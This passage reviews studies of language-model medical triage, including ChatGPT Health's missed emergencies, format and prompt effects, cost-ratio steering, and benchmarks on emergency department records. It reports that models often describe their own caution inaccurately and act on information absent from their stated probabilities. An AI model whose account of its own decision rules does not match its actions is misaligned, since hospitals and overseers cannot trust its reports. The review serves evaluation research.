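| Asthma, with results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
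| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |

The original prompt produced no errors on three of the four vignettes, so the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's result. The six models may be better than GPT-5-mini, the smaller model that ChatGPT Health ran on. But the comparison isn't exact, because the replication used only one variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health missed one emergency in four on those variants, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider that 25%, rather than 52%, the right figure to compare with theirs. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia.

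### Advice that depends on what the patient does next

All the free replies that the judges placed below D in these emergencies were at level C. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately and see someone that day. They also said the patient should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours.

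In the other version of the vignette, the patient's glucose is 320 mg/dL, and one of the replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues quote sets the limit for going to hospital at 250. A patient who followed this advice would be on the way to the emergency department within minutes, with or without a glucose meter. Yet the advice scores the same as telling the patient to book an appointment for the day after tomorrow.

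However, conditional advice works only if the patient reads all of it, does the check and acts on the result, and a sick person alone at night may do none of these. The asthma patient also has no such decisive test to do at home. The models recommended that this patient be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. Whether waiting a few more hours is acceptable depends on how fast the attack is worsening, which one message can't show.

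Of the free replies to patient-style messages, 60% made escalation depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search. A single-turn test scores such a reply as if the conversation were over. The original prompt avoided this problem by banning questions, but it then measured the model's best guess in a situation where the model would normally have asked for more information.

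Scoring also depends on who reads the reply. One judge found emergency advice in one of six replies to the original wording of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, and the other found it in five of the same six. A physician on the team reviewed a sample of replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. In the 15 most contested cases, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own preferred level was within the accepted range in only 6 of the 15, so much of the disagreement was about the reference answers.

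The asthma case is the clearest example. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for it, but the physician who reviewed the replies didn't think D was the only defensible answer. The main paper also says that the inhaler gave no relief, while the supplement says that it gave partial relief. One physician's opinion is weaker evidence than the agreement of three who worked from guidelines, but 28 of the 33 reported errors depend on the label for this case.

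Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in advice from a change in scoring. The models wrote a new reply for each format, so asking them to choose a letter may have made their advice more cautious. The researchers could have separated the two by asking the model to choose a letter after its free reply, or by having patients read the reply and say when they would seek care.

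Instructions can change the result too, and a prompt that helps one model reason about urgency may make another worse. In a single run, the researchers told the models to consider separately how serious the condition might be and how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% right, the highest score in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 66.7%, compared with 81.7% when it gave a single letter without this instruction.

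### Looking inside smaller models

Requiring a model to answer with a letter might change how it understands the case, or only how it turns that understanding into an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by examining models' internal calculations. They needed models whose inner workings are public, so they used three small ones: Gemma 3 with 4 billion and with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Qwen3 with 8 billion.

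A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each token, it calculates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The researchers gave each model the 60 vignettes in a patient's style, with or without instructions to answer with a letter. They then examined these numbers at the description of the patient and at the last token before the model began its answer.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's representation of the case, whether the emergency department was an acceptable answer, as it was for 28 of the 60 vignettes. They trained it on 59 vignettes, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each vignette had been left out once. The AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all three models, with practically no difference between the formats. The representations therefore contained information about urgency while the models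 processed the case.

They then did the same at the last token before the answer. When the models had to answer with a letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, about chance level, for Qwen. The drop for the smaller Gemma could be due to chance. At this token, the components of the representation that responded most selectively to medical content were inactive in all three models. In the two Gemma models, over 91% of the direct influence that the researchers could calculate on the letters came from components that responded most strongly to the answer instructions.

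The drop can't by itself explain why the two formats give different answers, because urgency was about equally hard to read just before a free-text answer, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49. Nor does it show that the models lose information about urgency when they have to choose a letter. Qwen was, if anything, slightly more accurate with letters than in free text, even though the classifier found no sign of urgency just before the letter, so Qwen must have used information that the classifier missed.

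The high AUROCs for the case itself also need some caution. These models read from left to right, so instructions at the end can't affect how they represent the earlier text, and much of the similarity between formats is automatic. The vignettes also come in pairs about the same patient, one with test results and one without. When the researchers left out one vignette, the other stayed in the training data, so the classifier may partly have recognised the patient rather than the urgency.

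The smaller Gemma got 55.0% right when it answered with letters and 71.7% in free text. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, its accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%, so most of the gap came from the original pairing of letters and levels. In the 14 cases that it got right only in free text, it had chosen B with letters when C was correct. The larger Gemma was ten percentage points less accurate in free text than with letters, and shuffling its letters made little difference.

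These results don't show what happens in larger models such as those behind ChatGPT Health. The effect of the format changed direction even between two sizes of Gemma. The small models also had to give the letter immediately, whereas ChatGPT Health wrote an explanation first and could use it when choosing. In the asthma replies, the explanation already played down the danger, which suggests some of those errors arose before the model reached the letter. The study also did not show that the components it identified cause the answers. When the researchers altered components linked to the format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

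### What to vary and what to report

An evaluator should test a model on the same cases twice, once requiring it to answer with a single letter and once letting it answer in free text, and should change only one thing at a time. The wording, the order of the letters and remarks from relatives each changed the answers of at least one model here, so a result from a single prompt could be due to that prompt alone. Cases with and without test results should be scored separately. Removing a test result may also change the correct answer, as it arguably did for the sore throat.

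The scale should distinguish advice to seek care within a few hours from advice to seek it within 24 to 48 hours. The four-level scale records both as a C, but in a fast-moving illness, most of the harm from delay can occur between those times.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it answers written in advance. For the ketoacidosis patient, the script could provide the glucose reading if the model asks for it. The evaluator would then score the final advice. Scoring the first reply separately would also make sense, because some patients will never send a second message.

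Reports should give the number of different illnesses used to calculate an emergency rate, the results for each illness, the direction of the errors, and how often the judges disagreed. They should also count replies that give no clear advice about urgency. Xiao and colleagues counted these for their respiratory questions and found 2 among 150 replies from ChatGPT-5.5 and 6 from Grok 4.1.

Asking a model to state its confidence adds another demand to the prompt and may reveal little about whether its answer is correct. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared in comparisons of answers to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

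Finally, evaluators should report the exact model, its settings and the date, and repeat the test when the product changes. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI had announced a new feature, Health in ChatGPT, so the answers from January may no longer match what users see.

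## Separating what a model knows from how cautious it is

When a model wrongly tells an asthma patient to wait until tomorrow, it may have underestimated the danger, or it may have estimated the danger correctly but required too much certainty before recommending the emergency department. These errors need different remedies. A model that can't recognise a worsening asthma attack needs better training or more information about the patient. Telling it to be more careful would mainly produce needless referrals, because it still couldn't identify the patients who need urgent care. If the model recognises the attack but its threshold for referral is too high, a sentence in the prompt might be enough to lower it.

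Researchers have long made the same distinction with doctors. Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012), in *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, asked 168 American emergency physicians what they would do for 30 injured patients described in vignettes. Half of the patients met the guidelines for transfer to a trauma centre, and the median physician under-triaged 80% of those. On average, the physicians distinguished poorly between severe and minor injuries and had a high threshold for transfer. Thresholds were higher among physicians whose hospital had no link to a trauma centre, but none of the recorded physician characteristics predicted how well they distinguished the injuries. A course on recognising injuries might therefore do little for a physician whose main problem is a high threshold.

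The most common error was keeping a patient for more scans before the transfer. Some physicians who did this may have recognised the injury but misjudged how much harm the delay would do, and neither measure isolates that mistake.

### Recovering a threshold from decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied this idea to language models in their study of emergency triage. They gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care now. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately. Neither question mentioned costs, and the model couldn't see one answer while giving the other.

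An invented example shows how the two sets of answers reveal a threshold. Two models give six patients identical probabilities but make different decisions:

| Patient | Stated probability | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained wrist | 3% | Stay | Stay |
| Familiar migraine | 8% | Stay | Stay |
| Stomach ache | 12% | Stay | Stay |
| Swollen calf after a flight | 20% | Go | Stay |
| Tight chest | 45% | Go | Stay |
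| Sudden drooping face | 90% | Go | Go |

Model 1 switches from "stay" to "go" at a threshold between 12% and 20%. Rearranged, the break-even formula gives a cost ratio of (1 − p)/p for a threshold of p, which is 7.3 at 12% and 4 at 20%. Model 1 therefore behaves as if a missed emergency were between 4 and 7.3 times as bad as a needless referral. Model 2 switches between 45% and 90%, so its ratio is between 0.1 and 1.2. The two models have the same AUROC regardless of the patients' actual diagnoses.

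If the patient with the tight chest is having a heart attack, Model 2 misses it because of its threshold. A third model might give the same patient a probability of 2%, lower than it gives the patient with the sprained wrist. That model would catch the heart attack only if its threshold were low enough to send in all six patients, so changing the threshold would be useless.

Real decisions are less tidy, and a model may keep one patient at home at 25% and refer another at 15%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by fitting a curve. For a choice between going and staying, the curve is

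chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^−(pM − (1 − p)F))

Here M is the cost of a missed emergency and F the cost of a needless referral, so the expression in brackets after the minus sign is how much worse it is, on average, to keep the patient at home than to refer them. A computer searches for the M and F that make the model's actual decisions most likely. The model's caution depends only on the ratio of M to F, while their size measures how consistently it applies that caution. With M = 50 and F = 10, the threshold for referral is a 17% chance of an emergency, and the model would refer a patient with a 12% chance about 6% of the time and one with a 20% chance about 88% of the time. With M = 5 and F = 1, the threshold is the same, but the model would refer these patients about 43% and 55% of the time.

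### How cautious the models were by default

The triage study ran six models, each at three reasoning levels, on the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. The main comparison used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. The models ranked these cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but their decisions differed much more than their rankings. At high reasoning and with no instruction about costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

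ChatGPT Health caught 31 emergencies and made about 51 needless referrals. The newer models caught at least 60 and made between about 61 and 143. Even if the model with the most needless referrals caught the fewest emergencies, it would have made only about three more needless referrals for each additional emergency caught. This ratio would be higher among real users, because fewer of them have emergencies. If 5% of patients had an emergency, the same rates would mean about seven needless referrals for each additional emergency caught. The newer models' defaults would still be better for anyone who considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless referral.

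To estimate the default cost ratios, Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 cases, including the textbook emergencies and those on which the physicians had accepted either C or D. They could use every case because the method compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and needs no correct answers. The ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious. They varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, so a developer who raises the reasoning level may change how many patients the product sends to hospital.

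*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* supports the same conclusion. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, but they ranked the 112 vignettes in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between the four triage levels. Almost all of the errors (763 of 786) were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most.

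The researchers then made a relabelling rule for each chatbot, which could, for example, change some of its urgency levels to less urgent ones. When they applied the rules to newly written messages about the same patients, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. This is what one would expect if the chatbots had drawn the lines between urgency levels in the wrong place. But because the patients were the same, the result doesn't show that the rules would work for new patients.

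### Telling a model what each mistake costs

If a model's caution can be adjusted separately from what it knows, stating a cost ratio in the prompt should change how cautious it is. Yamin and colleagues tested seven ratios, with a missed emergency costing from one-hundredth as much as a needless referral to 100 times as much. The prompt listed the two costs, told the model that it had training in decision analysis, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. The researchers then fitted a ratio to the model's new decisions and compared it with the ratio in the prompt.

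When GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health, was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50% without more needless referrals. If that is a relative increase on ChatGPT Health's 48%, the new share is about 72%, and more than a quarter of emergencies are still missed. On the larger set of cases, the share caught rose by about 30%, with slightly more needless referrals.

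When they could reason before answering, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed how cautious they were when reasoning was off. The two Claude models always adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. A hospital that asked one of them for a ratio of 100:1 would get a less cautious model than it had asked for. Stating the probability threshold directly, instead of the costs, gave similar results.

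Part of the effect may come from the prompt's other instructions. Telling a model to weigh probabilities against costs may make it decide more carefully, whatever the numbers are. The prompt with equal costs helps separate this effect from that of the numbers, because a request for more caution can't explain any difference between its results and the default prompt's.

Steering worked less reliably in the experiments on revealed preferences, which used older models. Yamin and colleagues asked four models to diagnose conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, and allowed them to defer the decision. After the researchers specified the costs, the fitted ratios usually moved towards the target, but many stopped short or went past it. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

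The models were also poor at describing their own caution. The researchers asked each model which cost ratios it would use, then checked how often those ratios, combined with the model's own probabilities, led to the decision it had made. The stated ratios matched only 24% to 60% of decisions, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked, while fitted ratios matched 61% to 82%. The fitted ratios had an advantage because the researchers had derived them from those same decisions. Still, a self-description that fails to match at least 40% of a model's decisions is of little use to a hospital.

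Rewording a decision can change a model's threshold for acting, even when the trade-off is mathematically the same. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, and expressed the same trade-off as a probability threshold, as how bad each of two errors would be, or as a bet. For example, a threshold of 10% is equivalent to a missed case being nine times as bad as a false alarm, and to a bet that wins nine points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the requested threshold in all three versions. Weaker models used different thresholds for different versions, often a higher one for the bet.

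### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A fitted cost ratio is meaningful only if the model's stated probability reflects the probability it acts on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They predicted which patients had a disease, first from the model's stated probabilities alone and then from the probabilities and decisions together. If the stated probabilities contained everything the model had inferred about the disease, adding the decisions would not improve the predictions.

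Adding the decisions to the stated probabilities improved the predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and disease, though a separate statistical test found some extra information in the decisions in all 16. On average across the diseases, the prediction error fell by only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. So a model may give two patients a probability of 10% but refer only the one who is ill. A fitted curve would treat this as an inconsistent threshold, even though the decision reflected information missing from the stated probability.

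The probability a model gives also depends on the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from which reasoning the model had written. The triage study asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the decision may have followed reasoning that would have led to a different probability. Even so, the fitted threshold generally agreed with 80% to 100% of the triage decisions. Many of the vignettes were probably too clear-cut for the threshold's exact position to matter.

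Correcting a model's probabilities can also change how cautious it is. In the diagnosis experiments, Yamin and colleagues gave the models the true probability of disease for each patient. The models then deferred fewer decisions, as if they now assigned a higher cost to deferring. The researchers had predicted the benefit of the better information by assuming that the cost ratio would stay the same, but the actual benefit bore little relation to their predictions. A clinic that adds a risk calculator's result to its prompts should therefore measure the model's threshold again.

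The triage study's probability question is also a problem because it asked how likely it was that the patient "genuinely" needed emergency care, and need is partly a value judgment. Most doctors would say that someone with a 10% chance of a brain bleed needs the emergency department, so a cautious model could reasonably answer 95% for this patient. The probability would then include some of the model's caution, and the fitted ratio would not capture it. Asking about an event, such as a bleed or failing breathing within the next day, would separate the estimate from the values more cleanly. The earlier experiments did this by asking about specific diagnoses.

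Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers every patient to whom it gives more than a 5% probability of an emergency, but 30% of the patients it puts at 5% actually have one. Its fitted ratio would be 19:1, which sounds very cautious, but measured against the patients' real risk, its threshold is 30% and its ratio only 2.3:1. A fitted ratio describes how a model acts on its own probabilities, so two models with the same ratio may refer patients at very different levels of real risk.

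### How much this explains about ChatGPT Health

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against needless referrals explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that caution varies between models. All 64 emergencies in the main comparison came from four vignettes about two patients, so a difference of a few percentage points could reflect a single detail of one case. The larger set covers more illnesses, but for 448 of its 640 emergencies, the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Answering "no" for these patients was defensible but still counted as a miss.

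A high threshold can't explain all of the misses either, as the researchers acknowledge. If ChatGPT Health had ranked patients as well as GPT-5-mini did and only used a high threshold, it should have caught more emergencies at its false-alarm rate. A model with an AUROC of 0.95 must catch at least half of the emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and one with a typical ROC curve would catch about 85%, but ChatGPT Health caught 48%.

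The gain from the cost prompt implies the same thing. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies without more false alarms, so its decisions must have become better as well as more cautious, unless the only patients between the old threshold and the new one happened to be emergencies.

The source of ChatGPT Health's reluctance is also unclear. The default ratios of all 18 configurations favoured safety, including those of GPT-5-mini, so the product was less cautious than the model it reportedly ran on. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the product's instructions and safeguards, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed with the product's published answers more often than the other models, which supports the comparison but doesn't prove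 it valid.

The answer format may explain part of the gap. ChatGPT Health chose from four levels, including a middle option of care within 24 to 48 hours. The models in the triage study had to answer yes or no, and a model that would have chosen the middle option might answer yes without it. Testing GPT-5-mini with both formats, with and without the stated costs, would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

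### What yes or no leaves out

In the triage study, "no" meant not going to the emergency department immediately, whether the patient would see a doctor in four hours, the day after tomorrow or never. The study treated every missed emergency as equally bad.

But the right ratio depends on the disease and the length of the wait, as in the earlier example of the slowly destroyed organ. No single stated ratio can therefore suit every patient, and fitting a single ratio mixes a model's values with its beliefs about time.

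Researchers could adapt the method to test whether a model takes the wait into account. They could keep each patient's description the same, vary how long the patient would wait after a "no" (such as two hours, 12 hours or two days), and fit a threshold for each wait. If the model accounts for the harm of delay, its threshold should fall as the wait gets longer, and should fall most for the illnesses that progress fastest. If the threshold stayed the same, the model would not be taking the wait into account, even if it ranked the patients well.

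### Who should set the ratio

Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a worried parent may reasonably want different ones. The patient suffers most of the harm from a missed emergency, which is a strong reason to let patients choose the ratio. But a frightened person at midnight may be unable to say how many needless visits they would accept, and they don't bear the consequences of a crowded waiting room. Clinicians know more about the effects of a delay, hospitals deal with the crowding, and insurers and public payers pay the bills, but an untreated emergency doesn't harm any of them the way it harms the patient.

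Patients who ask a chatbot for advice presumably assume that the advice is based only on their health. That assumption would be wrong if a payer had quietly set the ratio to save money. Whoever chooses the ratio should therefore tell patients what it is, for example by saying that the service sends about ten people to hospital for every one who needs it. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for priorities when it has none, or else use a cautious default and disclose it.

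Doctors have put numbers on this trade-off for chest pain. Dutch GPs surveyed for *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* wanted to miss only 0.1% to 1.0% of acute coronary syndromes, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* describes a survey in which most GPs would accept at most 50 needless referrals for each true case. That limit implies a cost ratio of about 50:1 and a break-even probability of 2%, which is far more cautious than the ratios of five and ten that improved GPT-5-mini's results.

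The acceptable rate of missed diagnoses is higher when the harm from over-triage is included. According to *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm*, emergency physicians in one survey would tolerate missing fewer than 1% of serious cardiac events, while 2% was acceptable in an analysis that included the risks of further tests.

The definition of a miss also matters. In *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, four risk scores missed between 3% and 9% of the patients who had a serious event. Two still met the usual 1% limit, because it applies to the patients a score classes as low-risk, and fewer than 1% of those had an event. Both figures describe the same errors, but a patient might find the first alarming and the second reassuring.

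There may be no threshold that achieves both an acceptable miss rate and an acceptable number of needless referrals. Under the American trauma guidelines, hospitals should transfer 95% of severely injured patients, even if up to half of all the patients they transfer have minor injuries. Only two of the 168 physicians in the 2012 study met both targets. Half of the patients in that study were severely injured, so a physician could have met both just by lowering their threshold enough to transfer nearly everyone. Where severe injuries are rarer, transferring nearly everyone would include too many patients with minor injuries, and only a physician who distinguishes severe from minor injuries well could meet both targets.

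Developers often make the choice through a scoring formula. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that searches for better triage programs and scores each one as 0.85 times its accuracy plus 0.15 times the share of emergencies it catches. A missed emergency lowers both parts of the score, while a false alarm lowers only the accuracy. With these same weights, a miss lowers the score about 1.5 times as much as a false alarm if a third of the test cases are emergencies, and about 4.5 times as much if one in twenty are.

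### Choosing a threshold from a clinic's own cases

A clinic that has decided on a ratio can find the matching threshold by having clinicians review a sample of its own cases. The model gives each case a probability, and the clinic tries different thresholds and counts the errors. In this invented example, 30 of 300 reviewed messages describe emergencies:

| Threshold | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Total cost at 5:1 | Total cost at 20:1 |
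|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 6 | 51 | 186 |
| 30% | 4 | 18 | 38 | 98 |
| 17% | 3 | 35 | 50 | 95 |
| 5% | 2 | 70 | 80 | 110 |

At a ratio of 5:1, a threshold of 30% gives the lowest total cost. The break-even formula would have given 17%, but this model overstates the danger. Only one of the 18 patients it gave a probability between 17% and 30% had an emergency. The clinic could apply the 30% threshold to the model's probabilities itself. It could also ask the model for decisions and state a ratio of 2.3:1, which corresponds to a 30% threshold, instead of the intended 5:1. The first option is safer with models that respond weakly to stated costs.

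This procedure corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, but it can't improve the model's ranking of patients. Yamin and colleagues note that it also stops working if the relationship between the model's probabilities and the real risk changes over time. The sample needs the clinic's usual mix of cases, because a sample with too many emergencies would make a low threshold look better than it is.

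A sample with 30 emergencies also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Missing 4 of 30 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 4% to 31%, so the clinic should check its chosen threshold on new cases before relying on it. Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds on the same cases they used to measure the results, which makes those results look somewhat better than a clinic should expect.

Measuring the threshold on vignettes instead of local cases may not work. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) had 45 emergency physicians treat simulated trauma patients, and compared the results for 38 of them with their hospital records. Among physicians who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, those who distinguished injuries better in the simulation also tended to do so in practice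 (a correlation of 0.46). Thresholds in the simulation and in practice had a correlation of only 0.22 across all the physicians, and the true correlation could be zero.

The study was small, and a language model doesn't have a physician's reasons to behave differently at work, such as a full ward or a reluctant specialist on the phone. But a model gets different input in use than in a test. This includes the developer's instructions, incomplete messages and earlier parts of the conversation, any of which could change its threshold. The clinic should therefore collect the model's probabilities through the finished product, using messages as patients wrote them.

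## Testing models on emergency department records

Emergency departments keep a record of every patient they triage, so researchers can test a model on thousands of past visits without affecting anyone's care. They give the model what staff wrote down at arrival, usually the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, and ask for a triage level. They have to hide everything that happened later, because a scan result or a doctor's diagnosis could reveal the answer. They compare the model's level with the one that staff assigned, with one that experts assign from the same notes, or with later events such as admission, intensive care or death.

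Staff assign every visit an urgency level, so tests that use these levels as the correct answers can be very large. But such tests also count the staff's mistakes as correct, so they can't show that a model is better than the staff. Staff also notice signs they don't record, such as a grey face or laboured breathing, so a model can fail because the notes left out the important sign. What happens to the patient later can reveal staff mistakes, but it also depends on the treatment and on changes nobody could have predicted when the patient arrived.

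### How often nurses choose the wrong level

Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million visits and wrote rules for judging each ESI level by the care the patient went on to need. For example, a level 3 patient counts as under-triaged if they needed a lifesaving intervention or certain critical drugs. By these rules, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. The under-triage rate is low partly because few patients are critically ill. Nurses assigned level 2 instead of level 1 to 47% of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arriving, and level 3, 4 or 5 to another 14%.

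Even a model that followed these rules perfectly would have matched the nurses in only 68% of visits. Some of the nurses' apparent errors were also reasonable. A level 2 patient with worrying chest pain counts as over-triaged if an electrocardiogram was the only resource they used, even though the nurse couldn't have known that in advance.

The rules can make fast care look like a triage error. In their later study of three time-critical conditions, Sax and colleagues counted heart attack patients as under-triaged if they reached the catheterisation laboratory within an hour but had not been assigned level 1. Of the 2,175 patients classed as under-triaged, at least 939 had been assigned level 2. When the researchers checked a sample of records by hand, they agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels. Many of those patients had heart attacks that paramedics had already diagnosed,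 and they passed through the department too quickly to receive any critical treatment there.

Under-triage rates also varied threefold across the 21 hospitals, so a model's triage decisions may closely match those of staff at one hospital but not at another.

### Agreement with staff in Greece and Germany

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. They compared the models' answers with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned when the patient arrived. They gave the models each patient's age and symptoms, plus the vital signs and level of consciousness if the physician had recorded them.

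| Model | Weighted kappa | Same level as physician | Average shift towards urgency | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.47 | 59.4% | 0.22 levels | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 0.38 levels | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.40 | 48.0% | 0.46 levels | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.30 | 36.7% | 0.67 levels | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.26 | 34.2% | 0.74 levels | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.26 | 39.5% | 0.26 levels | 2.1% |
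| GPT-5 Instant | 0.18 | 40.1% | 0.15 levels | 3.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher accuracy of 61.7% for the best models and ranks Claude level with DeepSeek, but the detailed results don't support either claim. The researchers also excluded answers that were in the wrong format or named a clinic that didn't exist. DeepSeek had the best agreement but gave no valid answer for almost one patient in ten, and a real department couldn't exclude those patients.

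All seven models over-triaged on average, but a model can do that and still under-triage many patients. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average shift toward over-triage, yet it disagreed with the physicians on about 60% of patients. If each disagreement was by one level, it over-triaged about 37% of patients and under-triaged about 22%. The same calculation gives about 9% under-triage for DeepSeek.

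Nedos and colleagues didn't report results for each ESI level, so the nearest evidence on the most urgent patients comes from a second task, in which the models chose one of 15 destinations for each patient. Claude did best overall but badly on the "shock room", with an F1 score of 0.19 out of 1. This score combines the share of shock-room patients it found with the share of its shock-room referrals that were right. The researchers suggest that missing vital signs may have contributed, but this is a weak explanation for errors about the sickest patients, because vital signs were missing mainly for patients with clearly minor problems.

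The models also had to predict whether each patient would be admitted. Claude correctly identified about 75% of the patients whom the physicians admitted and 76% of those they didn't. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, even though its triage levels were slightly too urgent on average. A hospital can't assume that a model which is cautious in one kind of decision will be cautious in another.

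In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the models with specialised triage nurses on 16,107 visits to a German university hospital. Agreement with the nurses, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that led the model through the triage steps in order reached the top of that range, and the researchers concluded that this kind of guidance mattered more than a model's size or design. The test covered only adults who walked in, so it left out people who came by ambulance, who are often among the most urgent.

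The German hospital also decides whether each walk-in patient needs the emergency department or an urgent care practice, which is closer to the choice someone makes at home. Every model agreed poorly with the hospital's decisions, with a kappa of 0.30 at most. Most models were also overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points across models. When the researchers repeated the test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases.

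### Adding guidelines and past patients

A general model's training data may include the ESI handbook but not how a particular hospital applies it. One remedy is retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In the Hong Kong study, Wong and Wong had DeepSeek-V3 choose up to two sections of the local triage guidelines for each patient. The program also found similar patients among 3,000 other visits to the same hospital. The model then made separate recommendations from the triage level definitions, the guidelines and the past patients, and reconciled them.

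Two senior nurses relabelled all 236 test visits from the arrival notes, without seeing the original level, and a third settled their disagreements. The model matched the final label for 54% of patients without retrieval and 80% with it. Retrieval raised weighted kappa from 0.80 to 0.90, close to the 0.89 between the two nurses.

DeepSeek's kappa without retrieval was much higher than in Thessaloniki, even though the model chose the right level slightly less often. One likely reason is that Wong and Wong deliberately included extra patients from the rarest levels, and a wider spread of levels tends to raise weighted kappa. Their reference labels also came from people who, like the model, had only the notes. Comparing kappas from different hospitals is therefore a poor way to rank models.

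Wong and Wong also grouped the five levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. Retrieval reduced over-triage from 68 patients to 30. Under-triage fell only from four patients to three, and the remaining errors affected sicker patients. Without retrieval, the model classified all 46 immediate patients correctly but put four urgent patients in the non-urgent group. With retrieval, it put no urgent patients in the non-urgent group but classified three immediate patients as urgent.

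At this hospital, urgent patients typically waited about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about 240, so the model without retrieval would have added about three and a half hours to the waits of four patients each. With retrieval, it would have delayed three patients who should have been seen at once by about half an hour each. The shorter delay could easily be more harmful, depending on what those three patients had, but all seven cases count equally as under-triage errors.

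Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested retrieval in other hospitals with an older model, GPT-4o. Without examples, GPT-4o chose the right triage level for 79% of practice cases from the ESI handbook, but for only 52% of patients at a Korean hospital and 57% in a set of American records. Adding the 40 most similar past patients to the prompt raised these figures to 82%, 72% and 68%. Adding 40 examples chosen without regard to similarity made almost no difference for the real patients.

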